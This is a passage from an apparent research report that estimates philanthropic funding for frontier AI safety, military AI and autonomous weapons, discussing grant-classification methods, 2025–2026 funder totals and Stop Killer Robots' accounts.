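Here T(a) is the total for area *a*, m(g) is the amount of grant *g*, and f(g, a) is the fraction of that grant assigned to the area, with the sum taken over all grants. Each grant's fractions must add up to one so that every dollar counts exactly once. This requires a fourth category for work outside all three areas, which is left out when calculating the shares. CNAS's work on economic tools might well belong in that category.

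The fractions are hard to choose. If each of the five lines of work at CNAS gets a fifth, the one on military processes gets $1.66 million. If the work on Chinese decision-making also counts as military AI, the military AI share doubles to $3.33 million. CNAS's project page gives no evidence that the five lines cost the same.

When a grant is split equally, each topic's share also depends on how the topics are grouped. Treating Hewlett's description as a list of five topics gives the military a fifth of the grant, or $55,000. But Hewlett groups the military with cybersecurity and biotechnology under one of three headings. Splitting the grant equally among the headings, and then among the topics under each, gives the military a ninth, or about $31,000.

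Someone who knows the grants can estimate the fractions instead. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants with a rough estimate of the share of each that supported AI governance. The estimated share is above 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for 11. The funder calls the estimates "just guesses" and gave them no official role in its budgeting. If the people who chose the grants could only guess, an outsider can't justify a figure as precise as 23%. The recipient's figures for staff time would be much better evidence, where they exist.

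The last rule counts the whole grant under every area it serves, as Candid (2019) does in the Peace and Security Funding Index. This shows the most that an area could have received. But it's a poor way to calculate shares, because a grant that serves three areas counts three times as much as a grant of the same size that serves one.

For the $8.3 million grant, the rules give these amounts for military AI:

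| Rule | Military AI |
|---|---|
| Keyword "military" in the stated purpose | $0 |
| Main purpose | $0 |
| Equal fractions, one line of five | $1.66 million |
| Equal fractions, two lines of five | $3.33 million |
| Full amount under every area | $8.32 million |

Assigning fractions of a grant to each area seems the best of the four methods for mixed-purpose grants, even though it involves guesswork. For grants with a single subject, it gives the same result as the main-purpose rule.

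### A think tank that also funds research

CSET poses the same problem on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* page describes a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to launch it. Two general support grants followed in 2021, for $8 million and $38.92 million, bringing the three grants to $101.9 million.

The founding grant was for policy analysis on the overlap between security and emerging technologies, with an initial focus on AI. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents. It also mentioned arms races and first strikes by states that fear losing their weapons. A study of any of these could be about military AI, frontier models or both, so the funder's reasons don't settle which area the grant belongs to.

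This grant is so large that moving ten percentage points from frontier AI safety to military AI shifts $5.5 million, more than fifty times the grant for the CNAS working group. An analyst could sort CSET's publications by subject and use the proportions to divide the grant. The result would be rough, because a two-page brief would count as much as a year-long data project, but other people could check it.

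CSET does most of its research in-house, but its *Foundational Research Grants* programme also funds outside technical teams. Grantees include the Center for AI Safety, for work on measuring and reducing deception by AI, and a Stanford group studying what access auditors need to frontier models. CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* offered up to $750,000 per project for work on better tools for releasing frontier models.

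*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names CSET among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025 but gives no amount. CSET's page doesn't list FAR.AI among its examples, so it isn't clear which part of CSET paid, but FAR.AI is a frontier AI safety organisation by any reasonable definition.

CSET's grant programme funds tests for deceptive models, which belong under frontier AI safety even though CSET describes the programme as exploring technical questions that bear on the national security implications of AI. These grants are separate from most of CSET's research, so they are not a reason to count all of its money as frontier AI safety.

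The usual way to avoid counting regranted money twice doesn't work well here either. In *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*, Clerkin (2025) explains that Candid's researchers flag and remove grants to organisations that also appear as grantmakers in the same data. Because CSET passed on part of its money and so appears as a grantmaker, this filter could remove the whole $55 million. It would be better to keep the large grant and leave out only the grants CSET made from it.

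### Labels that funders choose

Funders create categories for their own purposes and sometimes change them, so those categories are hard to rely on here, though using them would save a lot of work. The Packard Foundation made two 12-month grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are dialogues among scientists. It filed the first, $300,000 in 2025, under Special Initiatives. It filed the second, $150,000 in 2026, under two other headings: Just Societies, and Democracy, Rights, and Governance.

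Packard supported the same dialogues through two grants, first under Special Initiatives and then under democracy and rights, and its support fell by half. Someone who compared its programme areas would see funding drop to zero in the first and a new grant appear in the second, and might conclude that Packard had stopped paying for one kind of AI work and started paying for another.

Both grants seem to belong under frontier AI safety if they are classified by subject. The 2026 description refers only to "mitigating risks from AI", which could include military risks. If the agendas showed that the scientists had spent a day of each meeting on nuclear command and control, part of the money should be counted under military AI. The same rule should still apply to both grants, so that a change in the shares reflects a change in what Packard supported.

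Open Philanthropy's labels are more consistent, but they separate AI governance from other work, such as technical research, and don't show how a grant divides between frontier AI and military AI. In its table of 37 grants, Open Philanthropy estimated that more than 90% of CSET's founding grant supported AI governance, and it gave the same estimate for two grants for Scharre's work in 2020.

Open Philanthropy defines its main concern, "transformative AI", as software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It notes that even narrow systems could in theory qualify if the US and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and control and this led to a large war. Military AI can therefore fall within the category, which helps explain how Open Philanthropy labelled the CNAS working group, which set out to study confidence-building measures between states.

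### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

An outsider's careful cause-area breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round uses a method worth copying in part. It assigns each of the 89 organisations the fund recommended to one or two cause areas, based on the organisation's website and only on its work over the previous two years. The areas are AI, biosecurity, other global catastrophic risks, and a mixed group for everything else.

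The author then calculated two totals for each area. The minimum included only grants to organisations that almost certainly worked mainly on that area. The maximum also included the full grants to all other organisations that did some work on it. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million and the maximum $30.6 million. Their average, $29.4 million, is 86% of the $34.2 million in the breakdown.

Taking the average has the same effect as splitting each doubtful grant equally between its two areas. The four minimums add up to $31.8 million, which leaves only about $2.5 million, or 7% of the total, in doubt. The author would be "extremely surprised" if corrections moved any area by more than a few percent, and this confidence seems justified for the question the breakdown was meant to answer.

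The Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown separates AI from other causes. It can't show how the AI money divides among autonomous weapons, military AI and frontier AI safety, because all three would have the same label. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $783,000 for a centre for AI journalism, and $1,022,000 for the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work. The AI total would be the same whether the RAND centre spent half of its grant on military AI or none of it.

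The fund's list doesn't provide the missing detail. Every stated purpose begins with "general support", and none mentions weapons or armed forces. Even if the whole RAND grant went to military AI, which seems unlikely, it would be only about 3% of the AI money in the round. But a million dollars might be a large part of everything donors gave for military AI that year. Misclassifying the grant could therefore greatly change the total for the smaller area while barely affecting the larger one.

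Recipients may also never receive some of the recommended money, because $9.7 million of the $34.3 million depends on their raising money elsewhere. FAR.AI's $919,000 includes a matching pledge of up to $719,000, at 25 cents for each outside dollar. FAR.AI would have to raise about $2.9 million from others by the end of September 2026 to claim the full match.

### Checking the classification

If one person sorts all the grants, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from that person's habits. The standard check is for two people to sort the same sample separately, using the same written definitions, and then compare their answers. Trace's cause tags, most of which AI software assigned, could help choose the sample, but the two people shouldn't see them before sorting it.

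Suppose they sort 100 grants by main purpose, with these invented results:

| First person's choice | Second: frontier AI safety | Second: autonomous weapons | Second: military AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI safety | 84 | 1 | 3 | 88 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 88 | 4 | 8 | 100 |

The two people agree on 84 + 2 + 3 = 89 grants, but they would also agree most of the time if they chose at random in these proportions, because most of the grants are for frontier AI safety. Multiplying the two people's proportions for each area and adding the results gives the rate of agreement expected by chance, which is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.78.

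Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula, in which Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa here is (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.49 using the unrounded chance figure. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance, so this pair's agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

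Many researchers use Landis and Koch's verbal labels, under which agreement from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how well observers agree about broken upper arms, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary.

The table is more informative than the label. Both people put eight grants under military AI, but only three of those grants are the same. If the others differ in size, the two people's dollar totals could be far apart. Kappa gives a $20,000 grant the same weight as a $20 million one, so it makes sense to also report how many dollars are in dispute.

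A hundred grants drawn at random from an AI safety database might include no weapons grants, and a high kappa would then not show whether raters agree on the hardest cases. A better sample would include extra grants from peace foundations and security think tanks. Kappa depends on the mix of grants, so anyone reporting it should describe how they chose the sample.

Cohen's kappa is designed for sorting each grant into exactly one category, so it suits the main-purpose rule. Both papers on kappa include versions that allow several categories per item, which suit the rule that counts a grant under every area it touches. If grants are split into fractions, the simplest check is probably to compare how many dollars each person assigned to each area.

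Two people can agree on how to classify a grant and both be wrong. If they read only the words "artificial intelligence policy and governance", they would probably both put the $8.3 million CNAS grant under frontier AI safety and miss the work on military processes. To catch such mistakes, they should read the recipients' own pages for at least the largest grants.

### Reporting a range

After comparing their answers, the two people can discuss their disagreements and settle some of them. If they still can't place some grants, they should report a range for each area. They can find it by assigning each doubtful grant first one way and then the other, and taking the lowest and highest results.

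Here are five invented grants, worth $5.5 million in total:

| Invented grant | Amount | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A: tests of whether frontier models deceive users | $3.0 million | Frontier AI safety |
| B: campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons | $0.4 million | Autonomous weapons |
| C: study of software that recommends targets to officers | $0.5 million | Military AI |
| D: think-tank programme on "AI and security" | $1.0 million | Frontier AI safety or military AI |
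| E: general support for a disarmament group | $0.6 million | Autonomous weapons or military AI |

Grant E is like a gift to a campaign that has widened its remit, as Stop Killer Robots has. Each of the two doubtful grants can be classified in two ways, which gives four possible results. The last two rows of the next table show the results of splitting both grants in half and of counting both in full under each of their areas.

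| Treatment of D and E | Frontier AI safety | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| D frontier, E weapons | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| D frontier, E military | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| D military, E weapons | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| D military, E military | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Both split in half | 64% | 13% | 24% |
| Both in full under each area | 56% | 14% | 30% |

The range is 55% to 73% for frontier AI safety, 7% to 18% for autonomous weapons, and 9% to 38% for military AI. The three areas can't all be at the top of their ranges at once, so it helps to publish the combinations as well. Frontier AI safety receives the most in every row. Autonomous weapons receive more than military AI only in the first row, so it's unclear which of those two received more.

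Governments use a similar method to report climate aid. They mark projects whose main objective is climate separately from those where climate is a significant but secondary objective, and they treat the sum of the two as an upper bound.

The range has to allow for a doubtful grant belonging to none of the three areas. If the think tank spent all of grant D on export controls for chips, and the person counting left it out, the total would fall to $4.5 million. If grant E went to autonomous weapons, that area's share would then be 22%, above the top of the earlier range, even though the area had received no more money.

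A range calculated this way reflects only the doubts that somebody noticed. It doesn't account for grants missing from the records or grants that both people confidently put in the wrong area.

Asking about the largest doubtful grant is often the quickest way to narrow the range. If the think tank confirmed that it spent all of grant D on military AI, frontier AI safety's share would be fixed at 55%. The range for military AI would shrink from 29 percentage points to 11, and only the disarmament group's $0.6 million would still be in doubt.

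## How much goes to frontier AI safety

Donors gave about $566 million to frontier AI safety in 2025, based on the totals Manifund lists for the main funders. Coefficient Giving gave about 72% of that. The true figure could be about $90 million lower under a strict definition of the field, or higher if many grants are unpublished. Either way, it is far more than any estimate for earlier years, although some of the apparent growth comes from differences in what the older estimates counted.

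### Earlier estimates

The oldest series, in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), puts AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did almost all the work in 2014. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

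The Centre forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called this "a very loose guess". People have since cited the 2017 figure as about $9 million. The difference may arise because only some of the Centre's charts include an assumed $1 million for an organisation that teaches rationality.

The Centre tried to count money when recipients did the work rather than when funders announced the grants. For example, it assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It also included safety researchers at AI companies, at a cost of $300,000 each. The forecast's budget lines for 2017 include about $2.1 million for teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Without those teams, the forecast falls to about $8.4 million.

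80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives a much larger estimate of $40 million for risks from AI in 2019, or 10% of the $416 million that it attributes to donors in the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, made the estimate in early 2020 by adding part of a guessed $30 million from other donors to Open Philanthropy's average annual giving over 2017–2019. The estimate excludes donors who didn't give explicitly as effective altruists, so it probably misses some money for AI safety.

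Averaging made a big difference to 80,000 Hours' $40 million estimate. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank CSET a $55 million founding grant in 2019. 80,000 Hours doesn't list the grants behind its figure, but if it counted this one in full under AI, the grant contributed $18.3 million after averaging. A count of 2019 commitments alone would have included all $55 million, which is more than the whole estimate.

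A later overview, posted on a forum for effective altruists in 2023 and updated in January 2025, relied mostly on grant databases. It lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund for 2023, or about $80 million in total. The overview covers research on risks from advanced AI and excludes nearer-term concerns such as fairness and privacy. Its separate estimate for company safety teams is about $32 million a year.

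Including or excluding a single gift can change these tallies substantially. The overview's chart leaves out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift is larger than the 2025 total for all the main funders, but the institute didn't pass it on as grants in one year.

| Year | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending, including company teams |
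| 2016 | $6.56 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending, including company teams |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Centre for Effective Altruism | Spending, including company teams |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Three-year average of grants, plus a guess for other donors |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Forum overview | Grants from three funders |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Manifund | Totals for eight funders, on mixed bases |

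Dividing the last figure by the first would suggest that funding grew more than 300-fold, but I wouldn't

 rely on that ratio. The best evidence of growth comes from one organisation using the same categories each year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, so its giving roughly doubled. The 2024 figure is already more than three times what the forum overview gives for 2023. Some of that jump is probably real, and some may come from the wider categories.

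### The total for 2025

The 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eight funders with 2025 figures above zero. The total and shares here are calculated from its table.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | Grants on two public fund pages |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | A staff member's post |
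| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | Recommended grants |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | An entry on a forum |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | 3% | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | The funder's announcement |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1% | Data from its platform |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 0.2% | Public grants database |
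| Total | about $566 million | 100% | |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its $60 million is largely money that other people gave on its recommendation. According to Manifund, Longview reported directing more than $75 million in 2025, but that total includes causes other than AI.

Coefficient, SFF, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund publish lists of grants and together account for about 80% of the total. The rest is harder to check because, for Macroscopic and Longview, an outsider mostly has to accept a single round number.

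The total is probably too high. The largest overcount comes from Coefficient, whose $409 million includes $85 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which isn't only for AI. SFF's $35 million covers its whole 2025 round, of which about $29.4 million went to AI by the breakdown discussed earlier. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund, so that money is counted in two rows.

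Subtracting the whole $85 million, SFF's grants to other causes and the duplicate leaves about $474 million. This subtracts too much, since some of the Opportunities Fund's grants surely support AI safety.

The total may also be too low. The bulletin's table omits the Future of Life Institute, which made $7.08 million in grants in 2025. It also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which said it had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If that period covered all of 2025 and Astralis distributed the money evenly, it would add $20 million. Including both funders would bring the total to about $593 million.

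Other omissions look smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, but AI companies set up that fund, so much of its money may not count as philanthropic. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants from its catastrophic risks fund in six months. The total would not change much unless dozens of funders of that size were missing.

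Coefficient's unpublished grants are a bigger worry, given the gap between its stated AI giving and its public lists. A range of about $470 million to $600 million seems reasonable for disclosed funding, but we can infer little from it about undisclosed gifts.

### How far one funder dominates

Excluding the Opportunities Fund and counting just the $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund lowers Coefficient's share only slightly, from 72% to 67%.

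The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the funders' squared shares. For the eight funders it is about 0.54. Dividing one by that number gives 1.8, which means the money is slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half.

Giving also seems to have become more concentrated. In a rough comparison of the three funders in the forum overview, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) supplied about 57% of their combined money in 2023 and about 90% in 2025, even excluding the Opportunities Fund. Part of the change may come from how the two sources define AI safety. But the Long-Term Future Fund's giving did shrink, from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund.

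Estimates of total funding depend more on what Coefficient publishes than on what other funders publish. A 10% error in Coefficient's figure would be about $41 million, more than SFF gave in the whole year.

Recipients may depend on Coefficient even when they have several funders. Coefficient's three-year grant to FAR.AI could be up to 96% of the "multi-funder" commitments FAR.AI announced for 2025. Good organisations can still have funding gaps, partly because they want a wider range of funders and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer, according to a reply in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams.

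Coefficient Giving is one funder, but in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main partner. That figure covers all causes, and Coefficient hasn't said how much went to AI. Good Ventures' share of the AI safety total would be the full 72% if none of it did, and about 37% if all of it did and the fund pages include it. The true share is probably between the two.

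Conversely, one donor can supply several funders. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient's money, also provided $29.0 million of SFF's $63.1 million main round in 2026. The two organisations choose grants differently, but a fall in his wealth could reduce what both can give.

### Technical, policy and training work

Hardly any funder divides its total between technical research, policy and training. Coefficient comes closest, reporting $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025. If the same rules apply to both figures, this was about 45% of the $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the remaining $194 million went to security and fieldbuilding.

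Neither figure is labeled as including or excluding policy funding. The $58 million difference between the $409 million on the fund pages and the $351 million doesn't measure policy funding, because the pages are incomplete and one of the two funds covers more than AI.

Individual grants give a better idea of what the money buys. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) mentions $36 million for Redwood Research, a technical group, in November 2025. FAR.AI's $28.7 million pays for research and fieldbuilding, and another $25.6 million went to BlueDot, which mainly trains people. The three grants total $90.3 million, or 22% of Coefficient's total for the year.

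Schmidt Sciences' funding is easier to classify. Its $10 million went to 27 research projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Manifund. The Frontier Model Forum lists similarly technical projects, including one by Apollo Research on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

Policy work seems more common among some mid-sized funders. Longview's AI team supported US policy advocacy in 2025, along with work on controls built into AI hardware and on digital sentience. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is in governance, and Astralis funds international cooperation in Asia and governance capacity in Europe. None of them publishes a total for policy, so Coefficient's figures are not enough to conclude that policy gets very little.

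Funding for training is becoming easier to track because BlueDot now makes many small grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000. Coefficient handed its career transition programme to BlueDot in September 2026, along with a grant to support it.

The imbalance between technical and other work is an old concern. The Centre for Effective Altruism found that budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20% in 2016 while spending across the field doubled, and warned that this could leave gaps in advice for policymakers. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor now focuses mainly on technical safety and governance, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, but it is far too small to change the overall balance.

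### What funders expect to give in 2026

Manifund's expected figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, but they cover more than one kind of money.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Its own expectation |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Target on a hiring page since removed |
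| Macroscopic | $100 million | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis | $100 million | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Announced recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Its expectation for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
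| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Projection from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10 million | Yearly portion of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | $8 million | Projection from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | Mostly money left when the old fund closed |

Two of these funders are new. Lightcone Commons lets several donors use the same part-time evaluators, and the GTR AI Safety Fund will spend €50 million from the German investor Jan Beckers over three to seven years.

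Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is the most important figure. It appears to be for AI, and policy grants may be additional. Manifund's profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. But Muehlhauser describes about $1 billion in AI grantmaking from Good Ventures alone, with more from other donors. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and separately reported more than $150 million for biosecurity so far that year.

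Other reports about Coefficient are hard to reconcile with this. Smith reports that it was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, and The Next Web (2026) adds that about half of this was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, which wouldn't cover the AI and biosecurity money, let alone farm animal welfare. Perhaps the $2 billion counts payments during the year, while the AI figure includes multi-year promises. The $2 billion figure may also have been out of date, since Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August alone.

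The public grant lists for 2026 are still too incomplete to resolve this. In mid-October they showed $286.9 million across both funds, less than Coefficient says it committed to AI in August. A lower total than in the 2025 lists would therefore not mean that giving had fallen.

Several of the other figures could be too high. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants mentioned earlier come to about $130 million, well short of the $250 million figure. Astralis had mobilised just over $60 million by August and aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of the 2026 money may not reach recipients until later. The estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in Manifund's own database is $25 million, not $40 million.

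If each of these three gives its lower figure and Longview gives only as much as in 2025, the total would be about $1.54 billion, still 2.7 times the 2025 figure. A large increase is therefore likely even if many of the plans fall short, provided Coefficient's own figure is about right.

The total also counts some money twice. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot gets money from Coefficient. These overlaps are small compared with the uncertainty about the largest funders.

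Coefficient could also miss its target for lack of staff. Muehlhauser expects a newly hired AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and argues that with one fewer hire, that money usually sits unused for another year. A commenter doubts this because SFF's part-time evaluators recommend millions of dollars in grants within a month or two. The commenter also names five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply is that Coefficient increasingly looks for founders to start new projects, which takes much more staff time than judging applications.

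Beyond 2026, funding for frontier AI safety depends heavily on the share prices of AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that the planned IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, for all causes. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger.

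## How much goes to work on autonomous weapons

The best-documented spending on autonomous weapons work in 2025 was roughly $1.4 million, a figure that is partly extrapolated. All of it was by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 301 organisations that wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. The coalition's larger members and the Future of Life Institute also spend money on the issue, but it is hard to separate from the rest of their budgets. Adding plausible guesses for them brings the total to between $1.7 million and $4.6 million.

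### Five months of accounts

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* includes a financial statement for August to December, in Swiss francs. The main lines are below, with the smaller ones combined.

| August–December 2025 | CHF |
|---|---|
| Donations received | 720,939 |
| Grants received | 477,813 |
| Sales | 475 |
| **Total income** | **1,199,228** |
| Media and communications | 110,662 |
| Staff | 105,738 |
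| Support for national programmes | 68,351 |
| International action and meetings | 62,523 |
| Research and monitoring | 52,877 |
| Financial and other operating costs | 81,272 |
| **Total running costs** | **481,423** |

The grants in this table are income the campaign received, not money it gave away. The closest thing to money given away is the much smaller line for national programmes. Including some financial income, the association ended the year with a surplus of CHF 734,763, enough for about seven and a half months at the same rate of spending.

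These accounts cover five months because the campaign had no working legal body of its own before August 2025. It set up a Swiss association in 2023 but left it dormant throughout 2024. Mines Action Canada, a coalition member that also works on landmines and cluster munitions, managed the money and staff until the association took over.

The handover may have taken longer than the accounts suggest. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Stop Killer Robots expected the association to run independently only from early 2026, so Mines Action Canada may still have paid some bills in late 2025. The staff costs also suggest this. At the cost per post worked out below, the roughly $130,000 spent over five months would pay for about three people, but the campaign had seven staff in March 2024 and has since added an executive director. Some salaries could be listed under media or research instead, but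 the statement may not cover the whole team.

It also doesn't cover the coalition. The 301 members have their own budgets, and the association's accounts show only what passes through the association.

### Who pays for the campaign

Most of the money comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, which passes on gifts from others. The 2025 report doesn't name the original donors. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) describes them as an anonymous group of private donors based in Geneva, and later reports omit that description. The only donor the campaign names is United Peace International, a private Japanese donor that first appears in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

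A search of grant databases could miss most of the campaign's funding because the donors are private, the foundation is Swiss and may not file a Form 990, and for many years the money went first to a Canadian landmine charity. Recipients' accounts are a much better source, although they show what the campaign spent rather than what donors promised.

The campaign depends heavily on this one route. According to its 2024 report, its priority for 2025 was to find more donors and multi-year funding. The CHF 477,813 in grants could be a sign of progress, but it is unclear from the statement who made them. If governments made all of them, philanthropy would have supplied about 60% of the income for those five months. Figures from earlier years suggest a much higher share.

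### Rebuilding the earlier years

The campaign's financial year used to run from April to March, and it named each annual report after the starting year. The 2020 report includes full financial statements for the years to March 2020 and March 2021. In the first year, foundations gave $1,375,608 and governments gave $7,100, or 0.5% of income. In the second, foundations gave $1,133,336 and governments gave nothing.

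A further $25,379 that year came under "grants and contributions", with no source given. It might include the Ypres Peace Prize, which a Belgian city awarded to the campaign in June 2020. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024), the campaign later used the prize money to bring ten young campaigners to a meeting in Costa Rica. A city's prize would strictly count as government money, but the whole line was only about 2% of income.

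Mines Action Canada, which hosts the campaign, spent 1,961,894 on it in the first of the two years to March 2025 and 1,834,096 in the second, according to its *Biennial Report*. The report doesn't label the currency. Canadian dollars seem likely for a Canadian charity, but the campaign reported its own finances in US dollars.

The host's accounts don't show which income was for the campaign either. In the year to March 2024, Mines Action Canada received 1,963,672 from foundations, within 2,000 of what it spent on Stop Killer Robots. This match is a strong hint that foundations funded the campaign, though it could be a coincidence. The next year foundations gave 2,050,000, again enough to cover the campaign's costs. It seems reasonable to treat the campaign's spending in both years as almost entirely philanthropic.

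The table collects these figures. The conversions use approximate average exchange rates for the periods, which are $0.74 and $0.72 per Canadian dollar for the two years and $1.25 per Swiss franc.

| Period | Total spending | Support for members' projects |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2020 | $1.32 million | $422,782 |
| Year to March 2021 | $1.12 million | $428,660 |
| Year to March 2022 | Not included | $417,000 |
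| Year to March 2023 | Not included | $309,200 |
| Year to March 2024 | about $1.45 million | $224,900 |
| Year to March 2025 | about $1.32 million | $232,280 |
| April–July 2025 | In neither set of accounts | |
| August–December 2025 | about $0.60 million | about $85,000 |

The annual reports for the years to March 2022 and March 2023 would be a good place to start extending the series, since they contain statements of operations. The series could also go further back, since the campaign began in 2012 and published activity reports before 2020. Mines Action Canada's report ends in March 2025 and the association's statement begins in August 2025, so neither covers the four months between.

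The coalition grew from 174 members in March 2021 to 274 in March 2025, but its total spending changed less than that growth might suggest. If the later figures are in Canadian dollars, spending in the year to March 2025 was nearly identical to spending five years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

Stop Killer Robots' support for its members' projects fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024. This support consists mainly of small grants from a programme that began in 2018, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021). Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) gives $417,000 for work in 28 countries and several regions. In 2024 the total was $232,280 for 26 countries, plus regional and thematic projects, so the average per country was below $9,000. Because the campaign regrants this money, a tally that includes its total spending should leave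 these grants out of members' figures to avoid counting them twice.

The campaign's spending also depends on how much diplomacy happens in person. It spent $314,485 on international meetings and missions in the year to March 2020 and $21,680 in the next, when the pandemic moved most events online. In-person meetings have since resumed, and in May 2025 the campaign sponsored 19 campaigners to attend UN consultations in New York. That cost probably falls in the four months that neither set of accounts covers.

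### An estimate for calendar 2025

Comparing the campaign with other areas requires a figure for calendar year 2025. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that Mines Action Canada kept spending at its monthly rate for the year to March until the end of July.

| Part of 2025 | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | A quarter of the host's spending for the year | $0.33 million |
| April–July | The same monthly rate, continued | $0.44 million |
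| August–December | The association's running costs | $0.60 million |
| Total | | $1.37 million |

If the host's accounts are in US dollars, the total rises to $1.67 million. The four missing months account for about a third of either total, and any bills that Mines Action Canada paid after July would add to it.

Using income instead of spending for the last five months would raise the lower estimate to about $2.3 million, but spending is the safer measure because some of that income may be older money. In the years to March 2020 and 2021, the campaign put its surpluses, $109,578 in all, into a reserve, and it may have transferred what was left to the new association. Mines Action Canada's net assets fell by about 202,000 in the year to March 2025, although it reported a surplus of about 262,000. The published summary doesn't explain this gap of about 464,000, which may be related to such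 a transfer. If any of this was campaign money that later reached Geneva, counting it as income in 2025 would treat gifts made years earlier as new.

### Staff at member organisations

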